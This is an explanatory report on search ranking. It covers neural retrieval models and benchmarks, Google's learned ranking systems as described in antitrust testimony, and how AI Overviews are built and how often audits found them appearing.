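Nogueira and Cho tested BERT mainly on MS MARCO, a Microsoft dataset with about a million real queries and passages that people had marked as relevant. For each query, a system scored one divided by the rank of the first relevant passage, or zero if none was in the top ten, and these scores were then averaged. On the development queries, BM25 scored 0.167, the best earlier neural system 0.290 and BERT 0.365. They used less than 2% of the training data, and a version trained on less than 0.3% still beat the earlier record. The model had evidently learned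 most of what it needed from pre-training on ordinary text.

The TREC Deep Learning tracks, annual evaluations that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran from 2019, tested such models on MS MARCO texts and judged the results more thoroughly by having assessors grade many passages for each query. These tests are also dated now. According to *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers* (2026), BM25 scores an NDCG of 0.512 on the 2019 queries and 0.477 on the 2020 ones. Qwen3 Embedding, a dual encoder small by current standards at 0.6 billion parameters, scores 0.665 and 0.661 without a second stage. The 2019 set has only 43 queries and the 2020 set has 54, as *BracketRank* (2026) notes, so small differences between strong systems mean little.

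A cross-encoder can't process pages in advance because its input includes the query. Thakur and colleagues measured 450 milliseconds to rerank 100 candidates on a graphics processor, and about six seconds on an ordinary processor. Search engines therefore use cross-encoders only in the later stages of ranking, where they can't recover relevant pages that the first stage missed. On MS MARCO, BM25's top 1,000 results contain about 86% of the relevant passages, compared with about 98% for Qwen3 Embedding's.

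### Late interaction and distillation

ColBERT (2020) falls between the two. It keeps a separate embedding for each token of the page, computed in advance. For each token of the query, it finds the most similar token on the page, then adds up those best similarities. Suppose "bicycle" has a similarity of 0.9 with "bikes" and 0.2 with "fix", while "repair" has 0.3 with "bikes" and 0.8 with "fix". The page's score is 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7. Researchers call this late interaction because the model compares the query's tokens with the page's only in the last step. Storing an embedding for every token takes a lot of space. For 15 million biomedical articles, Thakur and colleagues report that ColBERT's index would take about 900 gigabytes, compared with 18 for BM25's.

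Distillation transfers some of a slow model's accuracy to a fast one. The slow model, or teacher, scores many pairs of queries and pages, and the fast model, or student, learns to imitate it. One method trains the student to match the gaps between the teacher's scores. If the teacher scores a relevant page 5 points above an irrelevant one and the student's gap is only 3, the loss is (5 − 3)² = 4. Unlike labels of "relevant" and "irrelevant", the teacher's gaps also show how close each comparison was. TAS-B, a dual encoder from 2021, was trained to imitate both a cross-encoder and a ColBERT model. On MS MARCO it nearly matched a cross-encoder, with an NDCG of 0.408 against 0.413, in about a thirtieth of the time.

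### Does it work on unfamiliar text?

Most of these results came from models trained on the same kind of data they were tested on. Thakur and colleagues built BEIR to test how well models work on other kinds of data. It covers 18 collections, including medical articles, financial questions, tweets, news and fact-checking, and they ran existing models on them without further training.

| Method | NDCG on MS MARCO | Average change from BM25 on BEIR's 18 collections | Time per query | Index for 1 million texts |
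|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.228 | – | 20 ms* | 0.4 GB |
| DPR | 0.177 | −47.7% | 19 ms | 3 GB |
| TAS-B | 0.408 | −2.8% | 14 ms | 3 GB |
| ColBERT | 0.401 | +2.5% | 350 ms | 20 GB |
| BM25, then a cross-encoder | 0.413 | +11% | 450 ms | 0.4 GB |

*On an ordinary processor; the other times are on a graphics processor.

TAS-B, a dual encoder, scored almost twice as high as BM25 on MS MARCO but beat it on only 8 of the 18 BEIR collections. The cross-encoder beat BM25 on 16. BM25, a formula from the 1990s with two constants, was thus a better choice than most dual encoders of the time for text unlike their training data.

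Some of BM25's advantage came from how the test collections were judged. For many collections, people had judged only the documents that existing systems retrieved, mostly by matching words, and all other documents counted as irrelevant. In a collection of COVID-19 research, 6.4% of BM25's top-ten results had not been judged, compared with 14.4% for a dual encoder named ANCE and 31.8% for TAS-B. Thakur and colleagues judged these documents themselves, without knowing which system had found them. BM25's score rose only from 0.656 to 0.668, while ANCE's rose from 0.654 to 0.735, putting it clearly ahead. TAS-B also improved but stayed well behind BM25.

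The dual encoders of 2025 and 2026 are much better on average. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) collects published scores on five BEIR collections, and BGE-M3, a widely used embedding model, beats BM25 on all five. BGE-M3 scores 0.375 to BM25's 0.236 on financial questions, and 0.725 to 0.665 on scientific claims. However, these collections may no longer be unfamiliar to the models, since four of the five have public training data that newer models may have used. *HAKARI-Bench* (2026) points out that models pre-trained on much of the public web may also have been trained on the test documents themselves, and that nobody can fully rule this out.

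Results on specialised text are more mixed:

- *RARE* (2026) finds that dual encoders beat BM25 overall, but by less on collections of financial, legal and patent documents, which contain many near-identical passages.
- On Indian government regulations, *Parser, Chunking, and Embedding Interactions in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that three of five embedding models beat BM25 in 72–86% of the set-ups, while another lost in 72%. BM25 did better on two of the four documents and the embedding models on the other two.
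- In *Teaching Nemotron Greek* (2026), a model adapted to Greek specialist text scored 0.667 on the fields it had trained on, against 0.585 for BM25. Outside those fields, BM25 was the stronger of the two.

So BEIR's warning no longer holds as a general rule, but an engineer with an unusual collection still can't assume that embeddings will beat BM25. Combining the two methods is usually safer than choosing one. In the Greek experiments, NDCG rose to 0.680 in the familiar fields and from 0.644 to 0.672 in the unfamiliar ones when the model's scores were merged with BM25's.

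### Language models as rankers

Large language models can also rank pages when prompted to. In listwise prompting, the prompt contains the query and a numbered set of passages, and the model writes out the numbers in order of relevance. Because the passages are together in one prompt, the model can compare them directly, unlike a cross-encoder that scores one page at a time.

A prompt typically holds about 20 passages, so a longer list needs several rounds. To rank 100 passages, a program can have the model sort the last 20, then move up ten places and sort the 20 there, repeating this until it reaches the top of the list. This takes nine calls, and a very good passage at rank 95 can reach the top. The process is still slow and expensive, so researchers have distilled the ability into smaller models. *Adaptive Retrieval for Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* describes one of these, RankZephyr,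 as a listwise ranker distilled from OpenAI's GPT-4.

Since 2025, many rankers have written out their reasoning before ranking the passages. Asked whether boiled seawater is safe to drink, such a ranker might first work out that boiling leaves the salt behind, then look for passages about dissolved salt. Wei and colleagues describe two main ways of training these models. One is to teach the model to copy a larger model's reasoning. The other is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several attempts and training favours the ones that lead to a better ranking.

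It isn't clear that the written reasoning improves the ranking. *Query-focused and Memory-aware Reranker for Long Context Processing* (2026) used the training data of ReasonRank, a reasoning ranker with 32 billion parameters, to train a model with 3 billion parameters that writes no reasoning. The smaller model scored higher on average than ReasonRank on BRIGHT, the main test for this kind of ranking.

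### How well do current systems handle hard queries?

In *BRIGHT*, Su, Yen and colleagues collected nearly 1,400 queries for which shared words or a similar topic aren't enough to find the right document. The queries come from question-and-answer sites, programming problems and mathematics competitions. One person asks why logs keep growing stems after a tree is cut down, and the useful document is about meristems, the plant tissue where cells keep dividing. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) explains that, for the question-and-answer sites, annotators found relevant pages by following the links in good answers. They then used Google to add pages on the same topic that don't help answer the question.

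BM25 scores 14.5 on the BRIGHT benchmark, where scores are NDCG multiplied by 100. General-purpose embedding models have not reliably done better. *Retrieval Grounding Latent Reasoning for Dense Retrieval* (2026) reports 11.4 for BGE-M3 and 14.0 for a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters. *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?* (2026) reports 23.3 for the best general model it tested and 29.4 for a dual encoder trained for reasoning. Small cross-encoders trained on MS MARCO made results worse. When one reranked BM25's top 100 results, the score fell from 14.5 to 8.3.

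The biggest early gain came from changing the query. GPT-4 first wrote out its reasoning about the question, and BM25 then searched with that text, which supplied the words it needed to find the right documents. This raised BM25's score from 14.5 to 27.0, the best result in July 2024.

Scores have risen quickly since then. The best was 40.3 in June 2025 and, according to *Lighting the Way for BRIGHT* (2025), about 46 at the end of August. In March 2026, INF-X-Retriever led with 63.4. It rewrites the query with one model and then searches with a dual encoder, without a computationally intensive reranker. Reasoning-trained dual encoders have also improved. Wei and colleagues list one with 8 billion parameters at 38.1 and the 32-billion-parameter ReasonRank at 38.0. They estimate that ReasonRank needs about a thousand times as much computation.

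A high score on BRIGHT may not carry over to other tasks. Esfandiarpoor, Osmulski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, tested INF-X-Retriever on a benchmark of business documents. Even with an embedding model that is strong on such documents, it scored 62.3, while the embedding model alone scored 64.4. Their own system is an agent, a language model that runs searches, examines the results and decides what to search for next. It came second on BRIGHT with 50.9 and first on the business documents with 69.2, but it took an average of 107 seconds per query, compared with 0.67 for an ordinary embedding search. That might suit a research assistant preparing a report, but few people would wait that long for a results page.

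Agents can also search without embeddings. In a different paper with the same main title, *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent only basic tools for searching and opening text files. On ranking tests drawn from BRIGHT and BEIR, it averaged 68.5, which was 21.5 points above the best conventional system in the comparison. Searching raw files suits a local collection much better than the whole web.

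### Where matching by meaning breaks down

Embeddings capture topics well but can miss negation, since "phones with a camera" and "phones without a camera" have nearly the same topic. The FollowIR benchmark tests a related ability. It narrows a search's instructions so that some previously relevant documents no longer count, then checks whether the system moves them down. Scores run from −100 to 100, and 0 means no response to the change. *Retrieval Grounding Latent Reasoning for Dense Retrieval* reports 7.2 for the larger Qwen3 model and −3.9 for BGE-M3, which on balance moved documents slightly in the wrong direction. *SmallReason-ColBERT* (2026) states that similarity search is also known to fail on queries about a text's stance, intent or irony.

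BM25 gives the most weight to rare words, including unusual names, but a neural network has seen few examples of them. DSSM did worse than simple word matching on queries such as "hey arnold", a cartoon, and "m t", a bank. These are anecdotes from an old model, and the pattern in newer models is harder to explain. In *Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026), a study of code search, BM25 beat a dual encoder on a fifth to a quarter of queries. Choosing the better method for each query would have added about 0.09 to NDCG. But nothing the researchers tried predicted which queries BM25 would do better on, including whether the query contained an identifier, such as the name of a function or variable.

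Embeddings can miss differences in exact numbers and phrases. The embeddings of "2023 annual report" and "2024 annual report" are likely to be close, although only one of the reports may be useful. Li and colleagues replaced an agent's embedding-based search with exact text search, and its accuracy on questions that require combining many clues rose from 69% to 80%. The team traced most of the gain to closer searching within documents that the agent could often find either way, so the result is weaker evidence against embeddings than it seems.

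The models in the 2021 BEIR tests used only the first 512 word pieces of each document, less than a tenth of a 5,000-word page. Engines can split pages into passages and score each one, and newer models accept longer inputs, but a single embedding still has to summarise all of its input. Training can also bias a model towards short or long documents. On the COVID-19 collection, the documents that TAS-B retrieved had a median length of 10 words, while ANCE's had 160. Thakur and colleagues attribute this to the loss function.

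### Why better scores may not mean better searches

Benchmarks usually compare a new model with BM25 or another single model. A commercial engine already combines many signals, including clicks, and some of them solve the same problem as the new model. If Google already rewrites "umass" as "University of Massachusetts", an embedding that connects the two adds nothing for that query. The improvement over a whole engine is therefore likely to be smaller than the improvement over BM25.

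The labels are also sparse. MS MARCO has about 8.8 million passages, but on average only about one is marked as relevant for each query, and annotators chose it from Bing's top ten results. If a new model finds a better passage that nobody has marked, the benchmark counts it as a mistake. A model can also score higher by learning which passages Bing and the annotators tended to favour. Like clicks, the labels don't show whether a passage is true. Rankers may also be biased in ways that readers aren't, for example towards machine-written text.

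BRIGHT's questions are long and technical, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that most benchmarks of this kind are far from everyday needs. Higher scores on these benchmarks may matter more for software that gathers material for a written answer than for someone looking for a bike shop.

Even on ordinary queries, an average can hide how few searches get a better or worse result. Huang and colleagues compared DSSM's top result with that of a simple word-matching formula on 16,412 distinct queries. DSSM's result was better on 1,985 queries and worse on 1,077, and the two were equally good on the other 81%.

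## Which learned systems does Google use, and how much did they improve its results?

A model that beats BM25 on a benchmark may add little to a search engine that already combines hundreds of signals. Google is the best-documented case, because its engineers testified in the US antitrust suit and its internal slides were entered into evidence. Pandu Nayak, who led its search quality team, testified for the company in October 2023. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 24* (2023) contains his answers to Google's lawyer, and the same court's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023) contains his answers to the government's lawyer that afternoon. Eric Lehman, who had worked on ranking at Google for over 17 years, testified for the government (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2023).

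Both men spoke under oath, and opposing lawyers could challenge them. But Google wanted to show that its quality came more from engineering than from its large store of click data, and Nayak's testimony supported that argument. The notes of the 2025 calls with Nayak and Hyung-Jin Kim are unsworn. Google's blog posts are the company's own claims, usually with examples but no data.

### From tens of thousands of pages to ten

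Google ranks pages in stages, like the systems described earlier. Nayak explained that its index puts pages that are likely to be good near the front of each word's list, and the engine works down these lists until it has tens of thousands of candidates. Formulas that need fairly little computation then cut the candidates to several hundred, using signals such as word matches, links, page quality, location and past clicks. Models that need more computation adjust the scores of the leading pages, and the user sees about ten.

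Until 2015, engineers wrote most of Google's ranking system by hand. Nayak called it "a deeply philosophical position" that they should understand in detail how their systems worked. They let programs fit some parameters, and used decision trees and other older kinds of machine learning in places. Google began using deep learning, which relies on neural networks with many layers, with RankBrain.

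| System | Arrived | What it does | Data it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navboost | About 2005 | Looks up how often users clicked a page for a query | 13 months of clicks |
| RankBrain | 2015 | Scores the text of a query and a page for relevance | Several months of search logs, then raters' scores |
| RankEmbed | Between RankBrain and DeepRank | Finds and scores pages whose embeddings are close to the query's | A sample of 70 days of search logs, plus raters' scores |
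| DeepRank | 2019 | Scores relevance using word order and context | Ordinary text, then search logs and raters' scores |

### Navboost: a table of clicks

Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Navboost Is Not A Machine Learning System & More DOJ Leaks* (2025) quotes Lehman: "Navboost is not a machine-learning system. It's just a big table." For a given query, the table might record that one page got two clicks and another got three.

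Google keeps separate counts for different places and for phones and desktop computers. In an example from a 2014 internal newsletter, people who searched for "Norton Pub" on a desktop computer usually wanted a publisher, while people on phones wanted a pub. The most-clicked results on phones were about a pub in Rochester, New York, which didn't help someone searching from California.

Because Navboost is a table of past clicks, it can't help rank results for a query that nobody has typed in the past 13 months, and Google says that 15% of each day's searches are entirely new. Click counts are also biased by a link's position on the page. In the notes of his 2025 call, published by the U.S. Department of Justice, Nayak described an early signal that compared how often Google showed a link with how often people clicked it. A Google engineer later developed a version that corrected for position.

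In 2017, Google cut Navboost's data from 18 months of clicks to 13, one of the few documented experiments in removing something from its search system. The company tested the change on sampled queries, had raters compare results side by side, and interleaved the two rankings for live users. Nayak testified that search quality did not change meaningfully. The oldest clicks therefore added little, but the experiment doesn't show how much worse Google's results would be without any click data.

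### RankBrain

RankBrain uses the text of a query and a page to score the page's relevance. Google trained it on queries and clicks from every language and region it serves, then adjusted it using human raters' scores. Nayak agreed that the raters' scores alone would not have been enough to train it. Google has to retrain RankBrain regularly so that it reflects recent events.

RankBrain's main advantage over a table is that it can generalise. If two queries differ by one synonym, their embeddings are close together, so evidence that a page suits one query is also evidence that it suits the other. Google's *How AI powers great search results* gives the example of someone who asks for the title of the consumer at the highest level of a food chain. RankBrain associates the words with animals rather than shoppers, and so connects the query to the term "apex predator".

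RankBrain ignores word order. Nayak pointed out that such a system can't distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". RankBrain also takes a lot of computing power to run, so Google applies it only to the top 20 or 30 pages.

### RankEmbed and neural matching

RankEmbed is a dual encoder, so it can help earlier in the process. Nayak told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that it adds a few candidates to those that Google finds by looking up words. Google later rebuilt it with BERT, the language model described in the previous section, and called the new version RankEmbedBERT.

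The 2025 remedies ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia cites Lehman's testimony that RankEmbed was trained on a hundredth as much data as earlier ranking models but gave better results. The court ordered Google to share the user data used to train RankEmbed with qualifying rivals. Google also uses RankEmbed's signals in FastSearch, a faster but less accurate search that supplies web pages to its Gemini language models.

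The evidence on how well RankEmbed handles rare queries is mixed. Nayak testified in 2023 that RankEmbedBERT was particularly helpful for them, but according to the notes of his 2025 call, RankEmbed can perform poorly on them. Both can be true, because RankEmbed helps whenever it finds a good page that word matching missed, but without word matching, nothing corrects its mistakes on unusual names and phrases.

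In 2018, Google introduced neural matching, which retrieves pages by comparing whole queries with whole pages. Google's example is the query "insights how to manage a green", from someone looking for management advice based on a personality guide that sorts people by colour. Neural matching is probably the public name for RankEmbed, since the descriptions and dates fit, but Google's post about neural matching doesn't mention RankEmbed.

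### DeepRank

When Google uses BERT to rank pages, it calls the system DeepRank. Unlike RankBrain, it takes account of word order and context.

Before DeepRank, Google responded to the query "can you get medicine for someone pharmacy" with a page about filling prescriptions. With DeepRank, it showed a US government page about whether a friend or relative can collect a patient's prescription. The important words are "for someone", but a formula like BM25 would give them little weight because they are so common.

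Google trained DeepRank first on ordinary text, then on search logs and raters' scores. It used a little more than half as much log data as RankBrain. Internal slides from 2019 describe the two systems as complementary. RankBrain had been trained on more searches and was better at predicting what people with unusual queries wanted, while DeepRank could interpret language and apply some common sense. Nayak said that by 2023 DeepRank was taking over more of RankBrain's role.

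According to an internal newsletter, DeepRank seemed able to learn the common sense that raters use to "guesstimate relevance", but not the vast knowledge of the world needed to predict what users would prefer. Nayak said that models like DeepRank cost more to train than RankBrain because they process words in sequence.

### What MUM does

MUM (Multitask Unified Model) is a language model that Google announced in May 2021. It has about a thousand times as many parameters as BERT, and it can write text as well as interpret it. Google said in a post that it was using MUM for specialised jobs, such as improving searches about COVID-19 vaccines, not for general ranking. It has made the same distinction in the guide to its ranking systems.

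In his testimony, Nayak described a larger role for MUM, saying it had contributed to about 90 launches in the previous year. One helped Google recognise searches by people at risk of suicide and show them a helpline, which doubled that feature's coverage in seven languages. Another helped select passages for featured snippets. For "can worms have seizures", Google had been showing a passage about whether worms cause seizures in people, and with MUM it found one about seizures in worms.

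Nayak also told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that Google had used MUM to improve RankEmbed, with "very significant improvements" in its main quality measure. This use in ordinary web ranking seems to conflict with the public statements. The likely explanation is that MUM helps train smaller models but doesn't score pages itself. Nayak said that running such large models fast enough for live searches was very difficult, and in 2021 he had written about using a large model to train smaller ones for particular tasks.

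### How much of the ranking is learned?

Each learned model adds a signal to a ranking function that engineers still control. Nayak said there was "no sense in which we have turned over our ranking to these systems". One reason, according to the 2019 slides, is that deep learning is "still a black box".

Engineers specify a large part of Google's ranking by hand. In notes published by the U.S. Department of Justice, Kim listed three basic signals: the links that point to a page, the words on it, and clicks, which historically meant how long users stayed on the page before returning to the results. Engineers combine these into a score for how well the page fits the query. A separate quality score, which includes PageRank, measures how trustworthy the page is. This score depends mostly on the website and stays largely the same across queries.

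Navboost belongs with the hand-specified signals because engineers can look up any entry in its table and see what it means. But the entries come from users, so a ranking based on hand-specified signals can depend heavily on the behaviour of millions of people, even without a neural network.

The learned systems also depend on user behaviour. Google's internal presentation *Logging & Ranking* lists RankBrain, RankEmbed and DeepRank among the systems that rely on search logs, and calls learning from logs "the main mechanism behind ranking". The presenter was trying to persuade colleagues to pay more attention to the ranking team's needs, and admitted to "selling something". In court, Nayak instead emphasised that newer models need less and less click data. The two accounts are compatible, since all three models still used some.

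The division between learned and hand-specified signals may also have changed a good deal since it was described in court. According to the notes of Nayak's 2025 call, Google found that it could break DeepRank's output into parts that resembled its traditional signals, and that combining the two worked better. Nayak added that Google was rethinking its whole search system to give large language models a bigger role.

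### How large were the gains?

Google's main measure of quality is information satisfaction, or IS, which runs from 0 to 100. About 16,000 raters around the world judge results using a 160-page guide that covers relevance and reliability. To test an idea, an engineer runs a fixed set of perhaps 15,000 queries through the changed system. Raters have already judged most of the results, so they only need to judge the new ones. A chart shown at the trial listed 616,386 such experiments in one category. These tests isolate a model's effect well because only the ranking changes.

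Nayak testified that RankBrain was the biggest improvement from any single search launch he could remember, and that DeepRank was the biggest since. He gave no IS figure for either, so it is unclear whether RankBrain added a tenth of a point or two points. For scale, he said that removing Wikipedia from Google's index would lower IS by about half a point, and that Microsoft's Bing had trailed Google by roughly three to four points at various times.

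The best-known number for RankBrain comes from an October 2015 Bloomberg report. Google asked its search engineers to look at some pages and guess which one its search engine would rank first. They were right 70% of the time, and RankBrain was right 80% of the time. RankBrain predicted Google's existing ranking better than the engineers did, but the test didn't measure whether it gave users better pages.

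When Google launched BERT in 2019, it said the model would help with about one in ten English-language searches in the United States. Google later said that BERT played a critical role in almost every English query. These figures count the searches BERT was involved in, but don't show how many results got better or worse. Even a model that helps on average can make many results worse, as Microsoft's DSSM did. Instead of such counts, Google's posts give examples of success that Google chose.

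The internal measure is also partly circular, because Google uses raters' scores both to train RankBrain, RankEmbed and DeepRank and to judge them. A model can gain points by learning the raters' habits, even if the test queries are new. Google's own engineers warned of a related problem on a 2019 slide: "Performance that rocks metrics may not impress users." Raters have only a few minutes to understand a subject that users may know from years of experience.

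Nayak answered that IS does track usefulness across Google's users as a whole. He described experiments that compared changes in IS with changes in how much people used search, including one that deliberately worsened the results by one IS point. People searched more when results were better, even though they didn't consciously notice the change. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on raters' opinions alone. However, the size of the effect is redacted, and the number of searches is an imperfect measure because people may search again when the first attempt fails.

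The evidence that the learned systems improved relevance is fairly strong. Nayak gave his account under oath, Google had a sound way to test each change, and it kept paying to run expensive models after testing them. But the evidence on how much they improved it is weak.

### Why outsiders can't separate the effect of learning

Google can measure a model's effect by switching it off and running the same queries again. Outsiders can only compare results pages from different times, and much else changed between 2015 and the early 2020s. Google added more maps, images and answer boxes, and more people searched on phones. Spammers changed their methods, and Google adjusted its quality signals in response. At times, the average web page grew so much that Google's index held fewer pages.

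People's queries changed as well. Nayak said that "every time we improve search, users ask us harder questions". If that is true, the share of satisfied users could stay flat for years while ranking improved. The share could also rise without better ranking, for example if websites published clearer pages.

Adding up the gains from individual launches wouldn't measure the total contribution of learning. If DeepRank has taken over work that RankBrain used to do, removing RankBrain today would worsen results by less than adding it improved them in 2015. To measure the total, Google would have to remove all the learned systems at once and compare the results with those of its current engine on the same queries and pages.

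### The comparison with Bing

Microsoft was using machine learning for ranking well before RankBrain. Its researchers had developed RankNet and LambdaMART by 2010. Nayak testified that he had heard Microsoft used a lot of machine learning in 2014 and 2015, but had not heard that it later used more than Google. In his 2025 call, Kim described Microsoft's systems as very complex and hard to repair because they relied on machine learning. Both men were describing a competitor, and Nayak had never worked at Microsoft.

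Bing used machine learning more heavily than Google did, yet Google's raters consistently judged Bing's results to be worse. This gap is weak evidence of how much either company gained from machine learning, because Bing also had a less complete index, especially for rare queries, and far fewer clicks to learn from. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google collected as much user data in 13 months as Bing did in more than 17 years.

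## How do search engines answer questions directly, and how often are the answers right?

Even when ranking puts a good page near the top, the user still has to open it and find the answer. Search engines have gradually taken over this work, first by finding the right passage on a page, then by copying an answer out of it, and now by writing an answer from several pages. Each step saves the user some reading but introduces a new source of error.

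### From passages to copied answers

Passage ranking, which Google introduced in 2021, scores the parts of a page separately, so one good paragraph can raise the rank of a page that is mostly about something else. For example, a long guide to bicycle maintenance may contain one paragraph about removing rust from a chain. That paragraph would hardly count if the engine scored the guide as a whole.

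Answer extraction picks out the words in a passage that answer the question. The model takes the question and passage together as input and gives each word two scores, one for how likely the answer is to start there and one for how likely it is to end there. It chooses the span with the highest total. Suppose the question is "when does the park open in winter" and the passage is "The park opens at 6 a.m. in summer and 8 a.m. in winter." If "6" has a start score of 3, "8" has a start score of 5, and each "a.m." has an end score of 4, the model returns "8 a.m.", which totals 9, rather than "6 a.m.", which totals 7.

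Two public datasets shaped this work. Stanford researchers released SQuAD in 2016 with more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, and by late 2018 Google's BERT was scoring higher than people on it. But SQuAD was easier than real search, because the people who wrote the questions could see the passage and often reused its wording, and every question had an answer in the passage. Natural Questions, released in 2019, used real Google searches. For about half of them, annotators found no answer on the Wikipedia page they checked, so a search engine also has to learn when not to answer.

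Featured snippets, which Google has shown since 2014, put a passage from one page above the links. The engine may pick a bad passage or a bad page, but the reader sees words that somebody published and can follow one link to check them. Even an accurate passage can mislead if the question assumes something false. If someone asks when Snoopy assassinated Abraham Lincoln, a snippet with the date of Lincoln's death would seem to confirm that Snoopy did it. In 2022, Google cut the number of featured snippets it showed for such questions by 40%.

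A language model can write an answer that combines facts from several pages and fits them to the question, which a copied passage can't do. The answer can also contain a statement that appears on none of those pages.

### How Google builds an AI Overview

A version of Google's Gemini model writes AI Overviews from pages that the search engine has just retrieved. Researchers call this retrieval-augmented generation, and Google calls it grounding. Without these pages, the model would have no information about events after its training, and readers would have no source to check.

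Google's *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, a documentation page for website owners, describes how Google chooses pages and links to them. Schwartz (2026) reproduced the main steps in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* when the page came out in November 2026. Together with Google's older documents, the page gives a fairly complete account of what happens after someone types a query.

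Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* says that an overview appears when Google's systems determine that generative AI can be especially helpful, for instance to someone who wants to quickly understand information from a range of sources. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) adds that the company must have "high confidence in the quality of the responses", and that it is cautious about sensitive, dangerous or fast-changing topics. Google doesn't publish its thresholds, so outsiders have to infer them by sending queries and counting how many return an overview.

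The model may then split the query into several related ones, a step called query fan-out. For "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds", Google's guide to generative search gives "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals" as possible fan-out queries. Google hasn't disclosed how many it runs, but Search Engine Journal reports unconfirmed outside estimates of 8 to 12 for AI Mode. The number is probably smaller for AI Overviews. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google On AI Overviews & AI Mode Being Isolated Systems (Or Not)* reports that Nikola Todorovic of Google described an overview as a normal search with a few fan-out queries.

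According to the November documentation, retrieval starts from the ordinary ranking. Google checks that the ranked results are relevant to the query, then gives the model snippets from them. The related searches add pages that cover other parts of the question. A page can appear only if Google has indexed it and is allowed to show a snippet from it. Sites can also opt out of appearing through a control that Google began testing in 2026, as described in Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*.

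Google can also fetch pages for its Gemini models with FastSearch, which is based on RankEmbed. According to the 2025 remedies ruling, FastSearch saves time by retrieving fewer documents and producing a shorter ranked list. The ruling discusses Gemini models in general, so it is unclear how much AI Overviews rely on FastSearch.

Resoneo (2026), a consultancy that advises websites on search, concluded from its own captures that AI Mode shares its retrieval system with Web Guide, an experimental results page that groups links by theme. It also cites an analyst at the software company Moz, who reported that Web Guide runs on FastSearch. If both claims are right, AI Mode uses FastSearch too.

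Finally, the model writes the answer from the material it received, then cites and links to pages that support it. Google calls this last step corroboration. When choosing which links to display, Google weighs relevance and quality against a clear layout and a varied set of sources. Under this description, the model could write a sentence first and find a supporting page afterwards, so the linked page may not be the source of the information. The documentation also describes the checks Google makes before showing a response and what site owners can do if Google misattributes their content.

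### AI Mode and the changes of 2026

Google's AI Mode began as an experiment in March 2025. It replaces the usual list of links with one written response and accepts follow-up questions. It has its own tab beside Images and Videos. According to PPC Land, a trade publication, Google built it for long, comparative queries that used to take four or five searches.

In May 2026, Google made it much easier to move from an ordinary search into AI Mode. It introduced an "AI-powered Search box", which it called its biggest upgrade in over 25 years, and put an "Ask Anything" box at the bottom of every AI Overview, where typing a question opens a conversation in AI Mode. Common Sense Media, a US non-profit that reviews media for families, notes in its risk assessment *Google Search* that users can't turn either feature off, although they have to click to enter AI Mode. They can avoid an overview for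 a single search by adding "-AI" to the query or switching to the "Web" tab.

In the same month, Google announced new ways for AI Mode and AI Overviews to show links, meant to help people find original content and the websites they value (Budaraju, 2026, *5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search*).

The underlying model also keeps changing. In November 2026, Google announced a Gemini 4 update for Search a couple of days after it began rolling out a broad ranking change. Schwartz objected that the two updates probably shouldn't overlap if the AI features are as closely tied to the ranking as Google says. The audits described below all predate the Gemini 4 update, so their figures may already be out of date.

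### How often do overviews appear?

Three audits published in 2026 sent large numbers of queries to Google. The largest, *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), ran 55,393 searches. Each day from 13 March to 21 April, a program collected the queries that Google listed as trending in the United States, in 19 categories such as sports and health, and entered each one into a browser with no search history.

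*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2026) compared AI Overviews with Google's ordinary results and with answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which could search the web. It used 11,500 queries of nine kinds in December 2025 and added separate sets on politicians and trending topics. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) tested 3,611 health questions in September 2026. The share of queries with an overview ranged from under a tenth to nearly all.

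| Queries | Audit | Share with an AI Overview |
|---|---|---|
| Trending topics | Grossman and colleagues | 8.1% |
| Trending queries | Xu and colleagues | 13.7% |
| Shopping keywords | Grossman and colleagues | 17.4% |
| General queries from real users | Grossman and colleagues | 51.5% |
| Trending queries phrased as questions | Xu and colleagues | 64.7% |
| "What is the politician [name] known for?" | Grossman and colleagues | 93.8% |
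| Requests for explanations, from Reddit | Grossman and colleagues | 94.6% |
| Detailed health questions | Agnoli and colleagues | 96.4% |

Most of this variation comes from the wording of the queries. Xu and colleagues found overviews on 64.7% of questions but only 9.5% of other queries. Overviews appeared for 84% of questions starting with "how" and 48% of those starting with "who". They were also more common on longer queries. But questions made up less than 8% of the sample, because a trending query is typically a team or a celebrity, and sports alone accounted for half of all searches. If half the queries had been questions, the same two rates would have put overviews on about 37% of all queries.

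Whether an overview appears depends less on the query's topic than it seems to. Overviews appeared for 27% of the trending health queries but 96% of the detailed health questions, and for 7.5% of trending queries about politics but 94% of questions about named politicians. Google may be limiting overviews on sensitive topics, as its documents suggest, but much of the difference could come from how people phrase trending queries.

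Overviews also seem to appear less often for newly trending queries. Grossman and colleagues found them on 4.8% of queries that had been trending for less than five days and on 12.7% of older ones. That fits Google's stated caution about developing stories, although Xu and colleagues recorded a rate of 32% on the day NASA launched its Artemis II mission to the Moon.

The studies are harder to compare because they were done at different times, and Google expanded AI Overviews from seven countries in 2024 to 229 by 2025. None of these figures is the share of all Google searches that produce an overview. The 51.5% figure is perhaps the closest, but it is based on queries from an older collection of searches on Microsoft's Bing.

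### Which pages do overviews cite?

The overviews that Xu and colleagues collected cited a median of eight pages, and 29.8% of the websites cited did not appear on the first page of results for the same query. The team concluded that Google uses a different mechanism to select sources for overviews than to rank results. Query fan-out, in which Google also runs related searches, is a simpler explanation for at least part of the difference. A page that ranks first for "best herbicides for lawns" could appear in an overview about weeds without ranking for the original question. Outsiders can't see the related searches, so they can't tell which explanation is right.

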